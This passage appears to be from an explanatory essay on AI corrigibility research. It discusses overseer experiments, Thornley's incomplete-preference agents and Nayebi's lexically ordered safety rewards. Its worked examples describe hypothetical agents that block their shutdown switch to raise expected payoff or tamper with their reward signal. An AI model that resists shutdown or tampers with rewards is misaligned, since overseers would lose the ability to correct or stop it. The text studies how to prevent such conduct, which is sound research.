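In Overman and Bayati's simplest test, an existing agent took a short route through lava on a grid. The overseer didn't know the agent's goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the agent asked when it came near lava, acted alone elsewhere, and finished its task without safety violations. They also trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on tasks that involve software tools, and this reduced safety violations.

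These results are reasonable evidence that the original theorem has practical use, but they don't show that uncertainty is sufficient. In the experiments, the agent learned to ask because the designers chose rewards that penalised violations, and the guarantee holds only while those rewards describe what the agent is pursuing.

### The opposite error

These failures also don't prove that corrigibility is impossible. A counterexample to "uncertain agents always defer" shows only that some uncertain agents don't defer, not that agents can't accept shutdown for other reasons. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists two approaches that don't rely on uncertainty about the goal. One changes the reward function so that the agent is indifferent to interruption, and researchers have used this to build versions of popular learning algorithms that don't learn to prevent interruption. The other makes the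 agent behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen.

The impossibility results also have conditions. *The Veto Variable* describes theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that meet a few mild-looking conditions. Such an agent will often interfere with its shutdown button, either to stop people from pressing it or to get them to press it, and will do so even at some cost to itself. Thornley proposes building agents that violate the usual assumption that, for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. His agents have a preference between two outcomes only if shutdown comes at the same time in both.

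For example, an agent that leaves its switch alone might have a 50% chance of early shutdown with a payoff of 5 and a 50% chance of late shutdown with a payoff of 10. It can instead give up 1 unit of payoff to block the switch most of the time, which gives a 10% chance of early shutdown with a payoff of 4 and a 90% chance of late shutdown with a payoff of 9. An agent that maximises its expected payoff blocks the switch, because that raises its expected payoff from 7.5 to 8.5. Thornley's agent compares payoffs only between outcomes with the same shutdown time. Blocking lowers the payoff from 5 to 4 for early shutdown and from 10 to 9 for late shutdown, so this agent leaves the switch alone.

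This works only if resisting shutdown lowers the agent's payoff. If blocking the switch raised its payoff before both an early shutdown and a late one, it would prefer to block. Training would also have to produce these unusual preferences, and the agent would have to keep them rather than fill in their gaps later. Clark accepts in *The Veto Variable* that such an agent falls outside his argument that human oversight is a disadvantage to agents with settled goals, because that argument assumes complete preferences.

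In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proves another impossibility result and proposes a way round it. The result concerns environments in which the agent can shut itself down for a reward of 0, cause a catastrophe, or tamper with its rewards so that it gets a large constant amount from then on. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, the tampered reward is 2.5 per step and the discount rate is 0.9. Ordinary behaviour is then worth at most 10, while the tampered rewards, which start at the next step, are worth 22.5. Nayebi concludes that no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all the criteria for corrigibility across this class of environments.

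The result depends on the agent having a single reward. Nayebi's alternative gives it several separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so it uses the task reward only to choose among options that score equally on safety. If obeying a shutdown request scores 1 on safety and 0 on the task, and resisting scores 0 on safety and 1,000 on the task, the agent obeys, and it would still obey however large the task reward for resisting was.

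An agent that ranks safety strictly above its work will do no work if that raises its expected safety score by even a millionth, unless the designers tell it to ignore differences that small. The safety rewards must also measure the right things, and a programmer's mistake in them could do the kind of damage that Carey described. The proof also assumes that the agent chooses in this order, so it would not apply to a trained system that had learned to pursue something else.
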